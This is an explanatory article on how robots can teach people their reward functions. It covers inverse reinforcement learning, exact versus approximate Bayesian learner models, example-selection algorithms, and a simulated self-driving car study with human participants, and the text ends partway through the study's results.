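# How a robot can convey its reward function to people: modelling the human as a noisy Bayesian learner

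## What people can infer about a robot's reward function

Many robots choose their actions by maximising a reward function, a rule that scores every way the robot could behave. The people around a robot rarely see this rule, so a passenger in a self-driving car or a worker next to a robot arm must predict what the machine will do next from its behaviour alone. Researchers study how a robot can communicate its reward function so that these predictions are accurate. They draw on algorithms that robots use to learn what people want, and on psychological models of how people interpret one another's actions.

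*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) starts with a car that has to change lanes quickly before a right turn. The car brakes suddenly and merges behind the vehicle in the next lane. A passenger who knows that this car puts safety far above speed expects the braking, but one who does not know this may be frightened. Hours on an empty highway would not have shown the second passenger much about the car's priorities, because cautious and aggressive cars both keep to the speed limit, stay in their lane, and change lanes in the same way when nobody is near. They behave differently when another vehicle is in the next lane and the car must either speed up and cut in front or slow down and fall in behind.

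### Features, weights and trajectories

To state such a trade-off exactly, roboticists describe behaviour by features, the measured properties that the reward function counts. The driving simulator of Huang and colleagues has five: closeness to the other car, acceleration, deviation from the initial speed, turning, and distance from the goal. Write φ for the list of feature values at one moment and θ for the list of reward weights, the numbers that say how much each feature counts. The reward is the weighted sum

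R = θ·φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₙφₙ.

A trajectory, written ξ, is the sequence of states and actions the robot goes through in one situation. Its score is θ·φ(ξ), where θ is the vector of weights and φ(ξ) adds up the features over time, usually with a discount that makes later moments count for less. The robot takes the highest-scoring trajectory that the situation allows. A large negative weight on closeness to other cars makes the robot drive cautiously. If that weight shrinks relative to the one on distance from the goal, the robot starts cutting people off. The weights the robot actually uses are written θ*.

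Writing the reward as a weighted sum of features rules out very little, because a single feature can be arbitrarily complicated. Models of this kind make a stronger assumption in supposing that the observer already knows which features matter and is unsure only about the weights. In *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, a doctoral thesis that extends the driving work, Huang (2019) concedes that real users may not know this.

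### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Usually the robot does the inferring. For instance, *Robot navigation from human demonstration* (2022) describes robots that learn to navigate by recovering a weighted sum of terrain features from routes a person demonstrates.

A robot's behaviour alone never determines a unique reward function. If every weight is zero, all trajectories score the same, so any behaviour is optimal. Doubling every weight doesn't change the ranking of trajectories. *Inverse Optimization* (2021) describes a less obvious family of equivalent rewards, formed by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. Over a long trajectory, these additions cancel except for a constant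 that depends on the starting state, so the best course of action does not change.

Better data does not always fix this. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) reports a simulation in which the learner had complete information about one optimal policy (the rule that determines what the agent does in each state) and about how the world responds to each action. The recovered reward reproduced the policy closely but was still wrong, even though there was no sampling error.

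A sensible learner therefore keeps a belief, meaning a probability distribution over possible weights, and revises it by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | θ) · P(θ).

P(θ) is the learner's belief before seeing the trajectory ξ. The likelihood, P(ξ | θ), is how probable that trajectory would be if θ were the true weights. When the learner sees the robot in several situations, they multiply the likelihoods together.

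All the psychology sits in the likelihood. The most common choice is the noisily rational model, which roboticists also call the maximum entropy model and which *Robot navigation from human demonstration* credits to Ziebart and colleagues:

P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(β θ·φ(ξ)).

A trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its reward, but worse trajectories remain possible. The parameter β controls how noisy the agent's choices are. An agent with a high β almost always chooses the best trajectory, and a lower β makes other choices more common.

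As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks a car is equally likely to be cautious or aggressive. Merging in front scores two points more than merging behind under the aggressive weights, and two points less under the cautious weights. With β = 1, an aggressive car merges in front with probability 0.88 and a cautious one with probability 0.12. Seeing the car merge in front raises the observer's belief that it is aggressive from 0.50 to 0.88, and seeing it do so again raises the belief to 0.98. On an empty road, both sets of weights make the observed lane change about equally probable, so the belief barely changes. If the observer assumed noisier choices, with β = 0.25, the first merge would raise the belief only to 0.62.

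Even under the exponential model, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a known result that, for a given noisily rational policy and any choice of values for each state at each time, exactly one reward function produces both. There are therefore as many candidate rewards as ways to choose the values. In practice, people can narrow the candidates by using a short list of features, a prior that excludes odd rewards, and behaviour from situations that differ in the right ways.

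### The person as the learner

In the reverse of ordinary IRL, the robot has θ* built in or has learned it earlier, and the person infers it. Bayes' rule still models the person's belief, but the noise means something different. In ordinary IRL, it represents a human demonstrator's mistakes. Here the robot acts optimally, and the noise represents the limits of the observer, who cannot reliably tell an optimal trajectory from a very slightly worse one. Huang and colleagues show that both interpretations lead to the same equation if the observer's confusion depends on how close two trajectories are in reward. Exact and approximate learner models differ in whether and how they account for this imprecision.

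In a small example from Huang, a robot moves on a grid with a dark blue square, a light blue square and some grey squares. The true weights are 10 for reaching dark blue, 1 for reaching light blue and −10 for entering grey. The observer considers four possibilities, in which either blue square is worth 10 and the other 1, and grey squares have a weight of −10 or 0. If the robot starts next to the dark blue square, it steps in, and the observer learns nothing about grey. If it starts next to the light blue square, it walks away from that nearby reward and goes around the grey squares to reach the dark blue one. Ignoring the light blue square is strong evidence that dark blue is worth more, and the detour is strong evidence that grey squares carry a penalty, because a robot with no such penalty would probably have cut through them. After this single trajectory, the observer's belief is concentrated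 on the true weights.

The evidence in that example comes largely from a path the robot did not take. The observer makes a counterfactual comparison between the robot's actual trajectory and the one that a robot with other weights would have chosen.

Choosing the starting square on purpose is a case of algorithmic teaching, in which a teacher uses a model of the learner to compute which examples will teach best. The robot searches over situations E₁, …, Eₙ for the set whose optimal trajectories give the highest P(θ* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ), the probability that the modelled person assigns to the true weights. Huang scores each example by how much it raises the logarithm of that probability. The intermediate terms cancel when the scores are added up, so only the belief after the last example counts. In the driving work, the robot behaves as it normally would, without exaggerating, in situations picked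 because normal behaviour is revealing there. The person would most likely see these examples in a simulator before riding in the real car. With passive familiarisation, a passenger instead waits for revealing situations to come up in traffic, which Huang estimates could take hours or even days. The choice of examples depends on the model of the learner, so examples that are ideal for a modelled observer may teach a real one little.

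### Evidence that people infer goals and preferences from actions

This model is useful only if people infer motives from behaviour in roughly the way it assumes. Two sets of experiments suggest that they do, at least in simple settings.

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. Across 99 stimuli, the average ratings had a cross-validated correlation of 0.97 with the predictions of a Bayesian model that assumed a noisily rational agent whose goal could occasionally change.

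That figure is less decisive than it sounds, because a crude rule that looked only at the dot's latest move reached 0.96. But the rule departed from people's judgments in some mazes where the dot walked around a wall that had a gap in it, then made moves that fitted A and B equally well. The rule then rates the two goals about equally likely, while people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. They were using the whole path and comparing it with one the dot had not taken, much as the grid-world observer does.

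Working out a trade-off takes more than picking one of three destinations, because two cars can drive to the same destination quite differently. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, come closer to testing this, because their model adds up the values of an option's attributes just as a linear reward adds up weighted features. They gave 85 students cards showing 47 choices, each made by an imaginary person picking one set of items over others. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular item. When the items were candies, the model's ranking correlated with the average human ranking at 0.98. When the items were electric shocks, and the students judged tolerance for a particular shock instead of liking, the correlation was 0.90.

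The average results do not describe every student. In the shock condition, a rule based on a single surface property of the choice, such as the number of options passed up, fitted 21 of the 39 students retained in the analysis better than the Bayesian model did, and the property varied among those students. A robot teaches one passenger at a time, and that passenger may differ from the average.

Another experiment by Jern and colleagues bears directly on the noisily rational model. Thirty people compared pairs of choices that would be equally informative if everyone always took the best option. Under that assumption, for example, seeing someone repeat a choice would add nothing. Participants treated repeated choices as stronger evidence, so they apparently did not expect people to always choose the best option. This finding concerns the noise that observers expect in others, and leaves open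 how much noise there is in the observers' own reasoning, which a teaching robot has to estimate.

### What a robot can convey, and how to tell whether it worked

So far the robot has had one fixed set of weights, and success has meant moving the person's belief towards θ*, but many robots don't have fixed weights. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, argues that robots should not take their reward functions for granted, since designers are bad at writing down what they want and users differ. A robot designed this way has an estimate of the weights and some uncertainty around it. If it conveys only its best guess, the person may think it has learned what they want when it has not. A robot arm that is still learning from its user therefore has to reveal both its estimate and its uncertainty.

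A robot can also convey its behaviour directly, without any claim about the reward behind it. This is sometimes the only option, because teaching a reward function works for robots that actually optimise one, and many robots run on neural networks that do so only loosely. But people can't generalise well from examples of behaviour alone. As Huang points out, if the network is flexible enough, an example of what it does in one state gives no information about what it does in any other, so the robot would have to demonstrate every state. Huang's solution is to show only the critical states, where the choice of action matters a great deal, and to tell the person that the robot has no strong preference elsewhere. A reward function is easier to generalise from, because a few weights determine what the robot does in thousands of situations, and a person who has grasped them can work out cases they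 haven't been shown.

Researchers usually test whether people understand a robot's reward function by asking them to predict what the robot will do. Asking people to state the weights would not work in practice, and it would measure the wrong thing. Someone who doubled every weight would get them all wrong but still predict an optimal robot perfectly. Huang and colleagues argue that a passenger needs an implicit, qualitative sense of the trade-offs the car makes. They decided against having participants drive as the car would, because people drive in their own style. Instead, they showed participants several possible trajectories in a new situation and asked which one matched the car's style.

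The Bayesian account supports this choice of measure. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), had already used one model both to infer an agent's goal and to predict what the agent would do in new circumstances. Applied to reward weights, the prediction is an average over all the candidates, each counted according to the observer's current belief:

P(new ξ | seen ξ) = Σ P(new ξ | θ) · P(θ | seen ξ), summed over θ.

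The test situations therefore need as much care as the teaching examples. If all the plausible weights lead to the same behaviour, as on the empty highway, a person who has learned nothing will predict correctly. A person can also answer correctly from memory when a test closely resembles something they have already watched. A correct answer is good evidence that the person understands the reward only when the situation is new and the candidate rewards would lead to different behaviour in it.

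## Perfect and imperfect learners: the models and the examples each one picks

Until 2012, research on algorithmic teaching dealt with classification, where a teacher picks labelled examples that pin down a category. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, extended it to tasks that take many decisions in a row, such as crossing a map. Their pupil was a machine that runs IRL without error. It assumes that its teacher acts optimally, so each trajectory it sees eliminates every θ under which some other trajectory would have scored higher. If it started with a uniform belief, it treats all the surviving θs as equally likely. The likelihood of this exact learner takes only two values:

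P(ξ | θ) = 1 if θ·φ(ξ) ≥ θ·φ(ξ′) for every trajectory ξ′ open to the robot, and 0 otherwise.

People learn less cleanly than this, and a robot that allows for the difference will choose other examples.

### What one trajectory rules out

In an invented example, a robot walks to a goal over ground with some muddy tiles. Each step reduces its reward by 1, and each mud tile reduces it by a further m. The true value of m is 3, but an exact learner starts out believing that 1, 3 and 5 are equally likely. In place A, the robot takes 2 extra steps to avoid one mud tile. A robot with m = 1 would have walked through the mud, so the learner discards that value. In place B, the robot crosses one mud tile to save 4 steps. A robot with m = 5 would have gone around, so the learner discards that value too. After these two trajectories, it is certain that m = 3.

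If the observer doesn't know the cost of a step, c, either, place A shows that m ≥ 2c and place B shows that m ≤ 4c. On a graph of m against c, each inequality permits only the values on one side of a straight line through the origin, which roboticists call a half-space constraint. Together, the two constraints leave a wedge of possible costs. More trajectories could make the wedge thinner but never reduce it to a point, because doubling both costs doesn't change what the robot does.

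The same logic works with any number of features. Suppose the robot takes action a in state s when it could have taken b. Write μ(s, a) for the discounted feature totals that the robot can expect if it takes a and acts optimally from then on. Since a must have been at least as good as b,

θ·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

This inequality divides the space of weights in two along a flat surface through the origin. In each state a trajectory visits, every action the robot could have taken but didn't adds another such division. If the robot acts optimally, the true weights lie in the region that satisfies all the inequalities.

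Some trajectories narrow down the possible reward functions much more than others. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) shows this on a grid with two rows of three cells. The robot's journey ends in the upper left cell, the cell next to it in the top row is grey, and the rest are white. From the upper right, the optimal robot goes down and around the grey cell instead of through it. With a discount factor of 0.9, that detour is optimal only if the penalty for entering a grey cell is at least 2.539 times the penalty for entering a white one. An exact learner can therefore learn as much from a single trajectory starting in the upper right corner as from the robot's complete policy. A less well-chosen trajectory shows only that neither colour is rewarding and that grey is no better than white, so the two penalties could still be equal.

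### Choosing a small teaching set

A teacher who knows θ* can work out in advance which constraints each trajectory would impose. Cakmak and Lopes score a set of trajectories by the volume of weight space that satisfies the constraints they impose. Their algorithm estimates this volume by sampling random points from a box of possible weights and computing the share that satisfies every constraint. It repeatedly adds the trajectory that reduces this share most. The method is greedy, since it picks the best next trajectory without planning further ahead.

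Greedy selection has a performance guarantee here, though greedy methods can do badly on other problems. Each trajectory rules out the same region of weight space whenever the teacher shows it, so it removes less new volume if earlier trajectories have already ruled out part of that region. This kind of diminishing return makes the volume removed a submodular function. By a standard theorem, choosing trajectories greedily therefore removes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the volume that the best set of the same size could remove.

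The trajectories the algorithm picks are easy to understand. On one of the study's two maps, the robot heads for a single goal over light and dark ground. When both kinds of ground carry the same penalty, one trajectory is enough, and it starts at the farthest spot from which two routes are equally long. When dark ground carries a higher penalty, the best starting point moves to a place where a short dark route and a long light route are almost equally good. The other map has two goals. If they are equally valuable, a single trajectory towards one is not enough, because it could also mean that the robot is avoiding the other. A learner that saw trajectories from random starting points needed about 16 times as many to perform equally well on the first map, and about 8 times as many on the second. Cakmak and Lopes also used the algorithm's choices to advise human teachers to show the robot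 choosing between real alternatives. People who received this advice gave more informative demonstrations.

Volume is a poor measure of what the learner still needs to know. If two actions are equally good in some state and the teacher shows both, the learner can conclude that their values are exactly equal. This reduces the remaining region to a surface with zero volume, so the algorithm stops even if there is more to teach. In an example from Brown and Niekum, it stops before the learner has seen anything about the relative rewards of two of the colours on the grid. Random sampling also estimates volumes badly when there are many features.

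Their own algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, uses constraints instead of volumes. It computes the robot's optimal policy, lists all the half-space constraints that the policy implies, and discards any that follow from the others. Each candidate trajectory covers some of the remaining constraints, and the algorithm keeps adding the trajectory that covers the most new ones until all are covered. A learner who has seen the chosen trajectories may still not know θ*, but every θ it considers possible (apart from a degenerate one that rewards all states equally) leads to the robot's optimal behaviour.

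On 20 random grids with eight features, the volume method picked between 5 and 8 examples on average, depending on how many random points it used. These sets were small because they were incomplete, and the learner chose a wrong action in 19% to 31% of states after seeing them. The set-cover method picked 17 examples on average, and the learner chose a wrong action in 0.7% of states. The set-cover method took about a second per grid, while the volume method took between nine minutes and nearly three hours.

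The set-cover method doesn't always find the smallest complete set. Brown and Niekum put its guarantee at 1 − 1/e, but that figure normally describes how much a greedy search covers with a fixed number of picks. The usual guarantee for covering everything with as few picks as possible is logarithmic. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves that, for a learner that copies actions instead of inferring a reward, the greedy teaching set is at most log(|A| − 1) times the size of the smallest one, where |A| is the number of actions.

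Examples from a single environment may not be enough to teach the reward function, however many the learner sees. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that two environments can share the same features and the same θ* while one of them never forces the agent to reveal some of its trade-offs. Their algorithm therefore first selects a small group of environments that together expose every available constraint, then selects examples within them. They tested it on 50 layouts of a six-by-six grid, 10 of which the learner never saw during teaching. On those 10, the learner had zero regret, meaning it lost no reward by acting on what it had inferred. It had substantially more regret when the same number of examples was spread over the layouts at random.

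### Why people cannot learn this way

To learn exactly, an observer would have to know, for each candidate θ, the best trajectory among all the ways the car could steer and accelerate, and confirm that the trajectory they saw earns just as much reward. Huang and colleagues point out that a robot learner often has the information for this. When a person guides a robot's arm through a task by hand, the robot records every joint angle and may also know the exact state of its surroundings. A passenger watching a car move can only roughly judge its speed and the gaps around it. Even with perfect measurements, they might not be able to distinguish between trajectories with nearly equal rewards.

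Small errors matter because elimination is permanent. If the observer wrongly judges a trajectory to be slightly worse than optimal under θ*, they discard the true weights and cannot recover them, whatever the robot does later.

The assumption came from the setting in which researchers developed IRL. Huang, Held and colleagues note in *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, a workshop abstract on the same project, that earlier work concentrated on people teaching machines and took exact inference for granted. When the learner is a person, the assumption leads to strange lessons. In the driving simulator, the robot could choose among 21,216 highway situations. In one of them, every candidate θ led to a trajectory at least slightly different from the car's own. An exact learner needs to see only that situation, so the teaching algorithm showed it and stopped. A person would have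 to notice all of those slight differences to learn as much.

The exact model also makes randomly chosen examples look adequate. When Huang and colleagues simulated an exact learner, a random sequence of situations taught it θ* just as well as the carefully chosen ones. The same random sequence was very uninformative for every approximate learner they simulated. If real people were exact learners, the robot's choice of situations would hardly matter, as long as it showed enough of them.

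### Two effects and three distances

For each candidate θ, the approximate learners of Huang and colleagues compare ξ, the trajectory the robot took, with ξ^θ, the trajectory a robot with weights θ would have taken in the same situation. The exact learner discards θ unless ξ is just as good as ξ^θ. An approximate learner instead uses the distance d between the two trajectories, and when d is small, it lowers the probability of θ only slightly or not at all.

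The effect is how the learner uses the distance d to update its belief in θ. Under the deterministic effect, the learner eliminates θ if d is greater than a threshold τ and otherwise keeps it without lowering its probability. This learner still sorts rewards into possible and impossible, but tolerates distances up to τ. Under the probabilistic effect, the learner multiplies the probability of θ by exp(−λd). A poorly fitting reward becomes less likely with each example but is never eliminated, and λ controls how fast its probability falls.

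The distance can take three forms.

| Distance | How the learner measures it | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based | d = θ·φ(ξ^θ) − θ·φ(ξ), the reward that a robot with weights θ would lose by taking ξ | one deterministic, one probabilistic |
| Euclidean | the average straight-line gap between the two cars' positions at each moment | one deterministic, one probabilistic |
| Strategy-based | 0 if both trajectories follow the same strategy, such as merging ahead of the other car, and infinite otherwise | one, because both effects give the same result |

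Two effects and three distances give five distinct models, because both effects produce the same model under the strategy-based distance. That distance is either zero, which leaves θ untouched, or infinite, which eliminates it, whether the learner uses a threshold or an exponential. The exact learner is the deterministic reward-based model with τ = 0.

Each distance represents a different hypothesis about what confuses people. Suppose that, for some θ, merging ahead and merging behind score almost the same. A learner who judges by reward finds the choice between them uninformative about this θ, while one who judges by position sees two very different manoeuvres and counts the choice as strong evidence. If the car instead merges behind in both cases but passes a metre closer to the other vehicle in one, someone who cares about safety margins may see a large difference in reward, even though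 the Euclidean distance is small and the strategy-based distance is zero. In the paper's tests with people, only the deterministic Euclidean model taught clearly better than the exact one.

Huang defends the Euclidean measure with psychological research on similarity. Straight-line distance roughly matches how people judge similarity when they can't easily separate the dimensions of what they see, as with an object's position. The measure compares trajectories moment by moment, so they must have the same length, or the robot must first align them in time. If the state includes quantities with different ranges, they may also need rescaling.

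Doubling every weight in θ makes no difference to the exact learner, but it doubles the reward-based distance d, so the approximate learner that uses this distance reacts more strongly to the same trajectory. Its conclusions therefore depend on the scale of the candidate weights as well as their ratios. The mud example avoids this problem by fixing the penalty for each step at 1.

### Noise in the learner and noise in the demonstrator

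The probabilistic reward-based model is the noisily rational model in another form. Substituting the reward-based distance into the exponential gives

exp(−λd) = exp(λθ·φ(ξ)) / exp(λθ·φ(ξ^θ)).

The numerator is the maximum-entropy likelihood, with λ in place of β. The denominator depends on θ and the situation, but not on the robot's trajectory. If the learner rescales the likelihoods for each θ to sum to 1 over all possible trajectories, the denominator cancels and the two models are identical.

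In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed a model for real driving and navigation data, which they describe as inherently noisy and imperfect. A low β in their model describes erratic drivers, while a low λ in the model of the human learner describes an imprecise passenger. No one could tell these two cases apart from the data alone, because both give a trajectory the same probability.

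As λ grows without limit, the approximate learner becomes the exact one, because exp(−λd) goes to zero for any positive distance d and stays at 1 when the distance is zero. Brown and Niekum prove a matching result for a standard form of Bayesian IRL. If the learner assumes that demonstrations contain no errors, only rewards that satisfy every half-space constraint keep any probability. Larian and colleagues find the same for learners who receive corrections, emergency stops or comparisons between trajectories. In each case, a noisy choice becomes a half-space constraint once the noise disappears. A robot that teaches people has to guess how close they are to the exact learner.

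Huang and colleagues skipped the rescaling step in their experiments and report that this made very little difference to the results, but without it the match with the maximum-entropy model is no longer exact. The unnormalised likelihood is at its maximum for any θ under which ξ is the best trajectory, however small its margin over the alternatives, whereas the normalised likelihood also depends on the size of that margin.

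### The mud tiles again

The mud example shows what the approximate learner gains from treating distance as a matter of degree. Take the probabilistic reward-based learner with λ = 1 and unnormalised likelihoods. In place A, a robot with m = 1 would have crossed the tile at a cost of 1, while the observed detour cost 2. The distance is 1, so the learner multiplies the probability of m = 1 by exp(−1), or 0.37. The other two values fit perfectly and keep their full weight. In place B, a robot with m = 5 would have taken the detour at a cost of 4, while the observed crossing cost 5, so m = 5 also gets a factor of 0.37. The probability of the true value is then

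1 / (1 + 0.37 + 0.37) = 0.58.

Doubling the numbers of tiles and steps gives a new place A, where the robot takes 4 extra steps to avoid two mud tiles, and a new place B, where it crosses two tiles to save 8 steps. The exact learner gets the same constraints as before, because 2m ≥ 4 simplifies to m ≥ 2 and 2m ≤ 8 simplifies to m ≤ 4. For the approximate learner, both distances rise from 1 to 2, so the factor falls to exp(−2), or 0.14, and the probability of m = 3 rises to 0.79.

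The table gives the learner's final probability for m = 3 under several models. The deterministic learner uses the reward-based distance with a threshold of 1.5, and the normalised version assumes that the robot has only two routes in each place.

| Learner | One tile, detours of 2 and 4 steps | Two tiles, detours of 4 and 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deterministic, τ = 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
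| Probabilistic, λ = 1, unnormalised | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Probabilistic, λ = 1, normalised | 0.51 | 0.77 |

A robot has a reason to prefer the larger patches of mud if it assumes either kind of approximate learner, but not if it assumes an exact one. The difference is extreme with the deterministic learner, which learns everything from the large patches and nothing from the small ones. The strategy-based learner treats crossing and going around as different strategies, so it would learn the same thing as the exact learner here.

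If the robot shows each of the small examples twice, the probabilistic learner multiplies by each factor twice and reaches 0.79, as it did with the larger patches. The exact and deterministic learners gain nothing from the repetition. In experiments by Jern and colleagues, people treated a repeated choice as stronger evidence, which favours the probabilistic effect on this point.

### How the robot picks its examples

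Huang and colleagues use the same selection method for every learner model. The robot starts with a list of randomly drawn candidate θs and gives them equal probability. For each available situation, it works out the trajectory it would take under θ* and calculates how probable the modelled learner would consider θ* after seeing that trajectory. It shows the situation that makes θ* most probable, keeps the learner's updated belief and repeats the search. It stops after ten examples, or earlier if no further example would raise the probability of θ*.

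In the mud example, suppose the robot can choose from all four places. A small patch would raise the probabilistic learner's belief in m = 3 from 0.33 to 0.42, and a large patch would raise it to 0.47, so the robot shows a large one first. It then shows the other large patch, which counts against the remaining wrong value and raises the belief to 0.79. Showing the first patch again would raise it less. For the exact learner, any of the four places would raise the belief to 0.50, so the robot has no reason to prefer one.

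The driving simulator offers far more situations, but the robot can compute the optimal trajectories and the distances between them beforehand. Huang reports that choosing a full set of examples from 1,000 candidate θs then takes less than a minute for each approximate model. The candidates are fixed from the start, whereas later grid-world work uses a particle filter (a set of samples whose weights change as the belief does).

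The robot's search is greedy, and Huang proves that it is close to the best possible for deterministic learners with a uniform prior. For these learners, each of the k surviving θs has probability 1/k, so the robot can raise the probability of θ* only by eliminating more of the others. A given trajectory eliminates the same θs whenever the robot shows it, but if it comes late, some of them may already be gone. Cakmak and Lopes relied on the same diminishing returns, but they measured a volume instead of counting candidates.

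The argument does not carry over directly to other learners. A probabilistic learner never eliminates a candidate, so there are no eliminations to count. With an uneven prior, eliminating one very likely candidate could help more than eliminating a hundred unlikely ones. Adding up the probability removed, instead of the number of candidates, relaxes both limits. If the likelihoods are not normalised, each example multiplies the weight of a given θ by the same factor regardless of when it is shown, so it removes less once earlier examples have reduced that weight. This argument fails for normalised likelihoods, because an example can then lower the weight of θ* as well.

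Even where the guarantee applies, the learner can end up giving θ* a very low probability. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and the best possible set of examples eliminates all 999 wrong ones. The greedy search is certain to eliminate at least 632 of them with the same number of examples. If it eliminated only 632, 368 candidates would remain, and the learner would give θ* a probability of only about 0.3%. In practice, the robot can check the final probability for its modelled learner directly, so the guarantee matters less than whether the model resembles the person.

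### Setting τ and λ

That resemblance depends heavily on τ and λ. If τ is too large, nearly every θ stays within the threshold and the learner learns almost nothing. If τ is too small, the learner is almost exact and learns everything the robot can teach from one or two examples. For λ, these effects are reversed.

Huang and colleagues chose these values without measuring them on people. They reasoned that people are teachable but imprecise, and so should benefit from seeing several examples. For each model, they tried the powers of ten from 0.00001 to 100,000 and kept the values for which the examples after the first raised the probability of θ* by at least 0.1. From these, they chose the value that led the robot to show the largest number of distinct examples. The longest resulting lesson had eight examples. This is a sensible starting point, but it assumes that people need several examples,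 so the length of the lessons is not evidence that they do.

Later, Huang simulated learners whose τ or λ differed from the robot's assumption by a factor of two. Learners who were more cautious about giving up candidates than the robot assumed learned almost nothing, and their probability for θ* stayed close to zero whichever sequence they saw. Less cautious learners did well with the sequences designed for reward-based or Euclidean approximate learners, but could not learn from a random sequence or from the exact model's single example. When the learner's caution is unknown, the robot should therefore assume the more cautious learner. The original search tried values a factor of ten apart, so the heuristic could easily miss a person's true value by enough to make the teaching fail.

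### Learners who know that someone is teaching them

None of these models includes the fact that the robot chose the examples on purpose, which a person in a training session would probably know. Brown and Niekum built a learner that uses this knowledge. For each candidate reward, it checks whether the examples look optimal and whether a good teacher of that reward would have picked them. If a different set would have taught the reward much better, the learner lowers that reward's probability.

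In one example, the learner sees a single short trajectory through a row of coloured states. Several policies are consistent with it, and ordinary Bayesian IRL rates them all as equally likely. A learner that expects informative examples reasons that a teacher who preferred black to every other colour would have shown a longer trajectory, from the far left to the far right. It therefore concludes that orange and black are equally good and that both are better than white. In a second test, the teacher moved balls on a table into one of four bins. Across 50 randomly generated rewards, the learner that expected informative examples needed fewer of them than the ordinary one.

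People might reason like this about a robot, especially in a simulator built to teach them how a car drives. This reasoning could help them if the robot chooses its examples the way they expect a teacher to, and mislead them if it does not. Huang and colleagues' five learner models make the same inference from a trajectory whether the robot selected it for a lesson or the learner saw it by chance in traffic.

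## A simulated self-driving car: testing the learner models on people

The robot produces a different lesson in the same reward function for each of the six learner models, five approximate and one exact. To find out which lessons work best on people, Huang and colleagues showed each one to a separate group and tested whether its members could recognise the car's driving style in new situations. They expected the lessons based on approximate models to work better than the one based on the exact model, but did not predict which approximate model would do best.

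### The highway

Every situation takes place on a three-lane highway with two cars. The autonomous car starts in the middle lane, always at the same speed, and has to either merge into the right lane or drive forward. The other car starts in any of the three lanes, at one of 16 distances ahead or behind and one of 13 speeds. It then keeps its speed or changes to one of four new speeds over one of four lengths of time, which makes 17 speed patterns. This gives 2 × 3 × 16 × 13 × 17 = 21,216 situations, which Huang divides into four classes.

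| Class | Situations | Other car's starting position | Autonomous car's goal | Its two strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 3,536 | right lane | merge right | speed up and merge ahead, or slow down and merge behind |
| Braking | 1,768 | middle lane, in front | drive forward | stay behind, or change lanes and pass |
| Tailgating | 1,768 | middle lane, behind | drive forward | change lanes, or speed up to keep a safe distance |
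| Other | 14,144 | anywhere else | either | none needed, because the other car is not in the way |

Two thirds of the situations are in the last class, and an observer learns very little from them. In the rest, the car's choice of strategy shows how it weighs safety against speed.

The true weights θ* are −64 for closeness to the other car, −0.1 for acceleration, −1 for deviation from the initial speed, −0.1 for turning and −0.5 for distance from the goal. The closeness weight is not directly comparable with the others, because Huang rescaled the other four features to run from 0 to 1 and left closeness on its own scale. Closeness follows a bell-shaped curve around the other car, stretched along its direction of travel. Huang says that with these weights the car is not overly cautious about keeping its distance. The modelled learners had to find θ* among 1,000 candidates.

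### Lessons for simulated learners

The team first tried the lessons on six simulated learners, one for each model. They added a seventh lesson made up of random situations, gave all seven to each learner, and recorded the probability each learner ended up assigning to θ*.

Each learner did at least as well with the lesson designed for it as with any other, as expected, since the algorithm had optimised the lesson for that learner. A robot's model of a real person will always be somewhat wrong, so it matters more how well a lesson teaches learners it was not designed for. The two lessons based on Euclidean distance did best with such learners, and they also taught those who judged trajectories in other ways.

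The exact learner became certain of θ* after any of the seven lessons. Huang doubted that people would learn equally well from all of them, but the team had not yet tested this.

### Teaching and testing people

Huang recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Huang excluded 30 of them for not paying attention, because they could not name the car's two possible goals at the end. This left 161 people, about 27 per group. Each person saw only one lesson, because examples from a second lesson would have interfered with what they had learned from the first.

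Participants watched the examples one at a time, in the order the algorithm had chosen. They then saw six test situations, one for each strategy in the merging, braking and tailgating classes. Each test offered four trajectories, two for each strategy, only one of which the car would take under θ*. Participants picked the one they thought best matched the car's driving style, and rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that each trajectory matched it. Huang used only alternatives whose reward under θ* was below a certain threshold, so that the wrong answers would not look too much like the right one.

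A correct answer earned the participant's confidence rating as a positive score, and a wrong answer earned it as a negative one. Someone who always reports confidence c and is right with probability p therefore averages

c·p − c·(1 − p) = c(2p − 1).

A person who guesses among the four trajectories is right a quarter of the time and scores −c/2 on average, where c is their confidence, or −2 at a confidence of 4. Someone who recognises the right strategy but can't tell its two trajectories apart is right half the time and scores zero on average. A group with a negative average score may therefore still have learned something.

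The score also depends on how sure people are when they are wrong. Someone who is guessing averages −1 with a confidence of 2, but −3 with a confidence of 6, so a lesson could raise scores just by making people more hesitant. This probably does not explain the results, because accuracy alone followed the same pattern.

### One lesson does better

The distance that the learner model used seemed to matter somewhat. Scores were highest after lessons based on Euclidean distance and lowest after lessons based on reward. The p-value, which is the probability of differences at least this large if the choice of distance had no effect, was 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. It made no detectable difference whether the modelled learner eliminated candidates or only lowered their probability. Elimination led to very slightly higher scores, mostly when combined with Euclidean distance.

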